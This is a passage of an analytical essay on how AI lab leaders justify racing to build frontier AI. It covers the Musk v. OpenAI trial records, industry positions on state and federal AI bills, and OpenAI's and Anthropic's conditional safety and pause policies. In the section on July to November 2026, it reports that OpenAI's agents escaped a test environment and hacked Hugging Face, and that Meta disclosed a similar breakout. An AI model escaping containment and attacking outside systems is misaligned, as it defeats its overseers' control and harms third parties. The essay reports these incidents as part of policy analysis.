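Altman wrote to Musk in August 2018 that he would probably take no equity, because "I'm not doing this for the money anyway" and he liked being free of conflicts. This is some evidence against greed, but it doesn't answer the question Sutskever and Brockman had asked him, since someone can want to run the most important company in the world without wanting to be paid.

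### Brockman's notes

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of it through discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman who he wrote for, he answered "Myself." He had no reader to impress, so the journal is better evidence than an email.

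In a 2017 entry quoted by Fortune (2026), Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). So he had a personal financial motive that OpenAI's public account of its mission left out.

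But a wish to be rich doesn't show that he thought the mission was false. In November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A B-corp is a business that pledges to serve the public as well as its shareholders.)

In the same notes, Brockman ranked the ways forward: a B-corp with suitable controls, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting with Sutskever to do "our own thing". He did not list leaving the work to Google or Tesla. That omission is hard to reconcile with his public remark that OpenAI's goal isn't to be the one to build AGI, though he may have thought neither company fit to build it.

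### The 2026 trial

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. Testifying under oath discourages lying, but witnesses can still believe a flattering account of their own past, and by the time of the trial all three men had fortunes or companies to protect.

Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). This is consistent with his October 2020 text to Musk, which said OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder,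 2026). The need to counter Google, which had been a reason to found a nonprofit in 2015, was by 2026 OpenAI's legal defence for having added a for-profit.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cut off Musk's lawyer when he brought up human extinction. TechRadar quotes her as saying that it was "ironic" for Musk to be creating a company in the same field despite these risks. But someone who sincerely believed the replacement argument would do the same, so the irony proves little about his sincerity. TIME (2026) reports that Musk also seemed to admit under oath that his company xAI "partly" trains its models on the outputs of OpenAI's. This was more awkward for him because he had offered xAI as a truthful alternative to labs such as OpenAI, and xAI is less distinctive than he suggested if it trains on OpenAI's outputs.

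The trial also produced material about Google DeepMind, but much of it came from competitors. In July 2018 Zilis passed on a rumour, heard from Altman and others, that some of Hassabis's inner circle met in a London coffee shop without phones because they didn't trust him. The rumour is poor evidence about Hassabis, but it shows what his rivals were ready to believe. His own 2016 email shows that he, too, considered a competitor's approach dangerous. He also had a commercial reason to object, because a well-funded lab that gave its research away could erode DeepMind's lead.

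On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours, and that the judge adopted their advisory finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether the founders had been sincere. Musk said he would appeal. More documents may come out in March 2027, when a Texas jury is due to hear a separate suit in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) reports that Apple has already settled.

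### Anthropic's pitch to investors and memos to staff

In spring 2023, soon after publishing *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company's pitch deck described a planned model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. Anthropic also told investors it believed whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

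In public, Anthropic was saying that it might have preferred slower progress and that it needed large models for safety research. The two accounts can both be true. A company could plan to pull ahead of newcomers while staying level with OpenAI, although an investor would naturally take "anyone" to include OpenAI. And if one winner will be impossible to catch, a safety-minded company has more reason to want to be that winner. But the same forecast appeals both to an investor who wants a monopoly and to a founder who wants to prevent a catastrophe, so neither has much reason to question it. Three companies still share the frontier in late 2026, so the forecast has not come true yet.

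Dario Amodei's memo on Gulf money reads like a reluctant concession. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) describes it as a Slack message to staff in which Amodei acknowledged the ethical complications of a plan that reversed Anthropic's earlier opposition to funding from authoritarian regimes. Amodei wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. He added that Anthropic had failed to stop AI companies from competing for closer ties with the Gulf and was now stuck with the result.

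This is the replacement argument applied to fundraising. Restraint would have been better if everyone had practised it, but one company can't afford it alone. Amodei gave his staff the same reasoning he gave in public, which is evidence against pretext. But he also applied it to a principle that Anthropic had previously been willing to give up money for, and did so when the company needed far more capital. The memo is consistent with either sincere or motivated belief.

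Private writing isn't always a better guide to what people believe than public writing. In March 2026 someone leaked a memo in which Amodei called Altman's public statements about the Pentagon dispute "straight up lies". Amodei apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", because he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements (Fortune, 2026). He had an obvious reason to say that once the memo was public, but people do write things in anger that they don't believe a week later.

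### Who chose what the public sees

| Record | How the private reason compares with the public one | Interest at stake | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, May 2015 | Largely matches | Influence over a new lab | Musk's lawsuit |
| "Honest Thoughts", September 2017 | Matches on avoiding one-man control, but adds money | Shares and control | Musk's lawsuit |
| Brockman's notes, 2017 | Adds a wish for personal wealth | A stake now worth almost $30 billion | Musk's lawyers, then OpenAI |
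| Hassabis's email, January 2016 | Matches his public concern for safety | DeepMind's lead | Trial exhibit |
| Anthropic's deck, 2023 | Adds a lasting commercial lead | Up to $5 billion in funding | Press, from company documents |
| Gulf memo, 2025 | Matches, but shows what Anthropic would give up | Capital to stay at the frontier | Leak |
| Memo on OpenAI, 2026 | Harsher than Amodei's later statement | Standing with staff and the government | Leak |

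Both sides in the lawsuit quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted on OpenAI remaining "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor." The fuller notes of that call, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), give the opposite impression. They show him asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or an ordinary company. OpenAI's post prints other passages of Brockman's journal at length but leaves out the one about $1 billion.

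Leakers also choose what to release. A memo that repeats what a company already says on its website isn't news, so the leaked memos probably make Anthropic look more inconsistent than its full correspondence would. But no co-founder's lawsuit has exposed Anthropic's early emails the way Musk's exposed OpenAI's, so the lack of an Anthropic equivalent to Brockman's journal isn't evidence that its founders had purer motives.

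Most of the OpenAI records also date from before 2021, when governments had hardly begun to consider rules that would slow the labs. They show how the founders justified building AI and raising money for it, but little about how they later discussed regulation among themselves. Brockman's journal won't provide those later discussions, because he testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in it in 2023.

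## How the argument was used for and against particular rules

Once governments began writing rules for frontier AI, the companies had to explain their objections in letters and public statements, so anyone can compare their stated reasons with what each rule would have done.

The replacement argument counts against a rule only if the rule would slow the careful firm more than its rivals. Most rules since 2022 applied to every large developer doing business in a given place, so an American lab could rarely claim that a rule would help another American lab overtake it. The companies usually pointed to foreign competition instead, or gave reasons unrelated to rivals.

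### Europe and California, 2022 to 2024

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a white paper, which TIME later published, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. That argument doesn't depend on who else might build such a model. In May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

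France, Germany and Italy warned about losing to competitors, by which they meant the American labs. In November 2023 they proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general models, partly because they feared holding back young European developers such as France's Mistral.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it. A company representative told TechCrunch, in *Disappointed but not surprised*, that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government because it affects national security and competitiveness. OpenAI also claimed that companies would leave California. In a reply reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the bill's supporters pointed out that it covered companies doing business in California, so moving away would not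 have exempted them. They added that the bill would have required large labs to do only the safety testing they had already promised.

If they were right, SB 1047 would have put OpenAI at no disadvantage to Google or Anthropic, and not much of one to anyone else. A legal duty can still be more expensive than a promise, because a state can sue over it. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Meta had the strongest case that it would be burdened more than its competitors. It released its models for anyone to download and modify, so it had less control over how they were later used. Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to xAI.

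In July 2024, Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurred and instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. A spokesperson also warned that the bill could weaken America's competitive edge. After lawmakers made several of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom later vetoed the bill.

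Amodei has since explained that he feared a rigid law would miss the real dangers. Anthropic had seen in its own safety policy how unimportant requirements can take up nearly all the compliance effort. This reason is plausible and doesn't depend on the argument about rivals. But waiting for a catastrophe is an odd way to regulate a technology that might kill millions of people.

### The attempt to bar state laws

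In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from such laws, citing China, and Google had asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier models.

The bar would have limited states' power to restrain AI developers, giving every American developer the same freedom. The replacement argument therefore supports the bar only if the dangerous rival is abroad. A lab that thinks its American competitors are reckless should want states to be able to restrain them, at least until Congress acts.

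Amodei publicly opposed the bar, although it would have spared Anthropic and its competitors the same laws. Congress rejected it after governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers objected. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that a later attempt to attach similar language to a defence bill also failed.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California tried again with SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

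Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry tied up in regulation. But he also wrote that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code. If the requirements overlapped that much, SB 53 would have delayed OpenAI very little and helped China very little. Lehane's complaint about duplication was a stronger argument than his warning about China.

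The federal option in his proposal could have weakened the bill considerably. OpenAI's agreement with the federal government was voluntary and covered tests of capabilities relevant to national security. A developer could have satisfied a mandatory state transparency law by joining a voluntary programme with a narrower scope.

Anthropic supported SB 53, which also applied to the company. This is only modest evidence against the idea that AI companies always fight regulation, because Anthropic already published a safety policy. The law required little change from Anthropic and made its rivals publish something similar.

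New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, it covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models, and would have barred them from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, called for a veto. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that large fines could endanger smaller companies. His second objection was weak because the spending threshold already excluded small companies.

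Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Act only after changing it. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that she gave companies longer to disclose safety incidents and reduced the fines. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. That is compatible with Clark's criticism if the company preferred the final version, but that preference would make RAISE weaker evidence that Anthropic seeks rules that burden it.

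### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

By 2026 the argument was about whether outsiders should check the labs' work. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Terms.Law (2026) reports that the bill applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, a trivial sum for a frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill.

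In April, OpenAI and Anthropic supported opposing bills in Illinois on who should pay for catastrophes caused by AI (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability, and Anthropic opposed it. Fear of a careless American rival can't justify such a limit, because the limit would protect that rival too.

The Massachusetts Senate went further in July 2026, passing a provision that would require independent evaluators to assess leading labs' models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that these evaluators would judge the danger themselves, whereas auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a lab follows its own guidelines. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to halt development. Anthropic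 called the proposal the strongest and clearest AI legislation in the country, while OpenAI and Google opposed it.

OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers feared. This resembles the replacement argument, since it assumes that attackers will get powerful AI from somebody and that defenders need OpenAI's models first. Donnie Fowler, who runs the company's state policy, likened the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart. If he is right about the work involved, the reviews could delay releases even though the state has no veto. But they would burden every leading lab, and OpenAI has not shown that its burden would be heavier than Google's or Anthropic's.

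OpenAI also objected to "fragmented oversight" and wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Uniformity is a reasonable goal, but states could also achieve it by copying Massachusetts, so it isn't in itself a reason to prefer the weaker rule. Illinois's law does have the practical advantage that it already exists and resembles those of California and New York.

Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), raised a different problem. They called the audit mandate premature and asked the state to first find out whether qualified auditors exist and what standards they would apply. This is a serious question because the field has few experienced evaluators, although a mandate might attract more by creating demand for them.

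| Rule | Whom it restricted | What the companies wanted | Reason involving competitors | Would it slow one company more than its rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models in the EU | OpenAI: no high-risk label for general models | European governments feared losing to American labs | Not OpenAI, but perhaps small European developers |
| SB 1047 | Developers of models costing over $100 million | OpenAI, Google and Meta: no bill. Anthropic: changes, then cautious approval | American competitiveness | Perhaps Meta, because of its downloadable models |
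| Federal bar on state laws | States | OpenAI and Google: federal override of state rules. Anthropic: no bar | The lead over China | No, it would have freed all of them |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | OpenAI: credit for EU or federal commitments. Anthropic: passage | Chinese firms would ignore the law | Very little, given the overlap with the EU code |
| RAISE Act | Developers spending over $100 million on computing | CCIA: a veto. Anthropic: criticism, then support | Harm to smaller companies | No, and small companies were exempt |
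| Massachusetts reviews | Leading AI labs | OpenAI and Google: no reviews of this kind. Anthropic: passage | Defenders would get cybersecurity models later | No company has shown that it would |

### Asking for a veto over one's own products

In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a frontier model, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. A qualified third party would first test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI had published its own federal framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not stop a release.

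A power to block releases is likely to harm the company with the strongest models the most. Anthropic experienced something similar that same summer, when it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would take a large risk in asking for such a power.

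Self-interest could also explain Amodei's position. He wanted the law to limit the veto to those four dangers and to guard against political favouritism. His company had already fought with the Pentagon, and a veto with legal limits might be better for it than officials restricting its models with few rules.

### From July to November 2026

The labs' calls for restraint grew in stages. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

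A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. They wrote that competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

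On 3 September five state lawmakers, including the sponsors of SB 53 and RAISE, urged the labs to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, 2026). Three of them also proposed a pact between companies, with independent verification, to pace development until safety research catches up. The pact would let labs restrain one another without waiting for Congress (Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

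In "An Alien Mind", published that Sunday, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Two days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the race.

By Berkowitz's account, three other leaders supported Amodei's position within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and his company announced that it would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Hassabis endorsed the direction but not yet the details.

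Amodei's plan included several possible agreements with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them in order of difficulty, from a ban on obviously dangerous uses, through testing before release, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. This position differs greatly from the claim that any slowdown hands victory to someone worse.

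ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. This may be partly because Meta was behind, and a company that is behind has reason to fear a rule that freezes everyone's position. But Musk, whose company was also behind, agreed with Amodei.

The White House accord that followed on 29 September was voluntary. On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improving AI, and pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a part of the proposal that is relevant to the earlier fights. Amodei wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. OpenAI's proposal of the same day was much less specific.

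### What lobbyists and political groups were doing

OpenAI spent the summer trying to limit how far states went in regulating AI. On 15 July, nine days before the Massachusetts Senate voted, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called for states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress sets a national standard. Lehane called this "reverse federalism" and warned states against highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes this approach as a backup plan that the company adopted when its push for a federal law stalled.

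Meanwhile, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that super PACs backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily to get a national framework that would override state rules. Leading the Future had also campaigned against the RAISE Act. Brockman's donations are his own and don't prove what OpenAI's policy is, but he helps run the company.

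Stan concludes that OpenAI cares less about which government makes the rules than about who writes them. A simpler explanation for part of this is that the company wants one national standard and sees matching state laws as the next best thing. That doesn't explain why the standard should be closer to Illinois's than to Massachusetts's.

OpenAI expanded its policy team in early September (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). It also became more supportive of audits. It backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). It also supported a similar audit requirement in the federal FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

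These endorsements complicate Bores's charge of hypocrisy, because OpenAI opposed the most intrusive version of audits while supporting milder ones. Bores also has a personal grievance, since he sponsored RAISE and Leading the Future made his campaign for Congress its first target.

Anthropic also spends money on politics, and its spending is at least consistent with its public statements. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and in June it promised substantial funding to promote its own legislative proposals.

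### Why the companies changed course

If the leaders were learning from new evidence, their positions should have changed soon after the evidence appeared, and in ways that addressed it. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 fits this pattern well. The July hack had not triggered California's disclosure rules, and a month later the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI had once fought the law. But the company wanted a narrow definition, covering AI that gets past another organisation's security and compromises its confidential information. In the same month, it wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers to oppose frequent outside reviews.

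Evidence alone can't explain the companies' positions on a coordinated slowdown. Meta disclosed a similar breakout days after OpenAI did, yet Zuckerberg reached the opposite conclusion.

A second possibility is that the labs had long wanted to slow down but couldn't do it alone. If so, we would expect them to support rules that bind all their rivals and let outsiders verify compliance. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 mostly fits this explanation. OpenAI's acceptance of embedded evaluators also fits, but its opposition to the Massachusetts reviews does not, because they would have bound its main American rivals equally.

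Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. If that is accurate, the request in the July statement was too limited. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab gains by racing even when it knows the others have slowed down, so verification alone won't stop the race. The labs would also need penalties, or a credible threat that everyone will start racing again. In a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to slow down if the others do, verification could be enough. The law Amodei outlined in November would work in either case if the government enforced it.

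Sacks suspects regulatory capture. If he is right, we would expect the companies to favour rules with high fixed costs, resist exemptions for small firms, and refuse to slow down until the law forces their competitors to slow down too. The record doesn't support the prediction about small firms. SB 1047, RAISE and the Illinois law all applied only above high thresholds, and Lehane asked California to exempt startups from rules that larger companies could more easily bear.

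On the night of 12 September, Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that they were after regulatory capture or influence over the election. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation, and both companies have since reported delays to their own work. By Sacks's test, the delays count in their favour, though their length matters. But a lab in a real collective-action problem would unfairly fail this test even if it sincerely wanted a common rule.

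Karpf's subtler accusation is that Amodei's proposals, however sincere, all benefit Anthropic because they would make rivals adopt practices it already follows. That is largely true of transparency laws and embedded evaluators, but less true of a government veto or of the waiting period Amodei proposed after Karpf wrote. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If the lab paid them, they would depend on it, and if they earned far less than the staff beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron and wants the government to impose oversight instead. Since Amodei now proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, the two disagree less than they did in September.

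The companies may also have been trying to avoid harsher rules. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first was perhaps the industry's only way to escape a crackdown on terms set by others. The appeals came 51 days before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to outlaw the most advanced AI. If this explanation is right, companies would endorse mild rules as alternatives to strict ones and lose interest when the threat of strict rules fades.

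OpenAI's conduct in Massachusetts closely matches the first half of that prediction, since it offered the Illinois law as a substitute. Anthropic's conduct does not match, because it supported the stricter bill and Amodei's proposals became more demanding after the elections. He also declined to ask for the usual reward, a federal law that overrides state laws. But the threat had not disappeared by then, so his November essay is only a partial test of the prediction.

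Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the proposed Massachusetts requirement is still in a conference committee because the House version of the bill contains no AI rules, and that it will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027. In September Lehane promised that OpenAI would support state laws that strengthen AI safety, and international standards for when development should slow or stop. The company could withdraw its August objections before the deadline without the risk of falling behind any American rival bound by the same law.

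## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for when they would pause or stop development or strengthen their safeguards, and both have since made those rules depend more on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

If the aim is for somebody careful to lead, a company should be willing to make way for a careful rival. OpenAI promised this in its 2018 Charter because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

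The worked example shows why a sincere believer would make this promise. Staying in the race made sense there because the rival was twice as dangerous. If both firms carry a 15% risk, it no longer matters which one leads, and a second firm mostly adds pressure to hurry. If that pressure adds 10 percentage points, the overall risk rises from 15% to 25%.

OpenAI left most of the trigger undefined. It planned to settle the specifics case by case, and wrote that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". It also named nobody to judge whether a rival qualified, so by default the decision would fall to the people who would have to stop competing.

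Even the numerical condition is ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI and a careful rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival meets the condition but isn't clearly ahead. If the rival had made the same promise, each company might have to step aside for the other.

The Charter did not require OpenAI to tell anyone when it considered whether a rival qualified, so the company could have assessed and rejected candidates in private. Anthropic was an obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. But when Altman called Anthropic an "authoritarian company" in February 2026, he in effect denied that it was value-aligned.

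In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause and its cap on shareholders' returns as ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In the April 2026 principles, which dropped the promise, OpenAI acknowledged that it is "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years ago (quoted in index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*). In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that five core principles guide its work. The Charter was still on its website that month, so it is unclear whether the promise still applies.

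OpenAI's growth is not a good reason to drop the promise. A large company can lend a careful rival more researchers and computing power, and its withdrawal would reduce competitive pressure more. But growth does mean that OpenAI would have to give up far more to keep the promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

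Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not steal and misuse it, and that malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic has committed to projects rather than results. It plans ambitious security research, central logs of its development work that AI systems will search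 for problems, and regular tests of its models' alignment.

Anthropic's main reason for tying its safety policy to what rivals do is the replacement argument. It writes that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

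When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. It cited a RAND report, which judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the 2023 promise required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards. The difficulty explains why keeping the promise might have badly hurt the company, but Anthropic still needs the replacement argument to explain why keeping it would have been bad for the world.

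That argument depends on how careful the rivals are. In Gan's model of equally careful labs, one lab's restraint lowered the risk of catastrophe.

Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause just as it was about to matter. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that the company had walked back a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. In April, after comments from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to pause, but the earlier pledge mattered because it required Anthropic to do so if conditions became dangerous.

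### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

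Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. With three companies at the frontier, Anthropic is most likely to face a close race.

The required evidence also makes a delay less likely, because serious doubt about one rival releases Anthropic from the second promise. If Anthropic is 90% confident that each of four competitors is careful, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 66% confident that all four are careful. Anthropic's leaders also benefit from doubting a rival.

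Anthropic could have responded to careless rivals more narrowly by keeping its 2023 promise and adding an exception. The table compares how the three rules apply to a highly capable model with inadequate safeguards.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | 2023 promise | 2023 promise with an exception for careless rivals | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are clearly far behind | Pause | Pause | Delay |
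| They are close and clearly careful | Pause | Pause | Delay until at least as safe as they are |
| One is close and clearly careless | Pause | Continue | No promise to delay |
| It can't tell how close or careful they are | Pause | Pause | No promise to delay |

The replacement argument explains why a company would want to continue when a careless rival is clearly close, but not why it should also continue when it is unsure about its rivals. A defender could say that labs rarely have clear evidence about one another, so an exception limited to clear cases would almost never apply and a careful company might pause by mistake. That is a real drawback, but continuing by mistake could also do harm.

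Anthropic added a check on its own use of the argument. If it decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because rivals' models would pose much of that risk anyway, it has to describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company, have to approve. Anthropic can remove sensitive details from the public version, but outsiders should still be able to examine some of the premises that companies usually leave unstated.

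### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI made its own safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what protections a model needs once it reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, such as speeding up AI research. A section on marginal risk in the April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system at one of those levels without comparable safeguards.

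Under its Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published the update.

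OpenAI argues that strong safeguards achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Its reasoning differs from the replacement argument because it does not claim that weaker safeguards would make anyone safer. Strong safeguards often do achieve less in that situation, but the clause could let one careless developer lower the standard for all the others. Suppose three labs each have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with a score of 40. Under a clause like OpenAI's, all three could drop to 50, because each would still be more protective than the fourth. They would have to stay above 40, so the clause does prevent an endless spiral. But each of the three might conclude that its own change added no meaningful risk, as each of Glover's bandits could say about a single bean.

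OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that rivals' models already pose when it makes ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not apply the conditions on marginal risk to these decisions.

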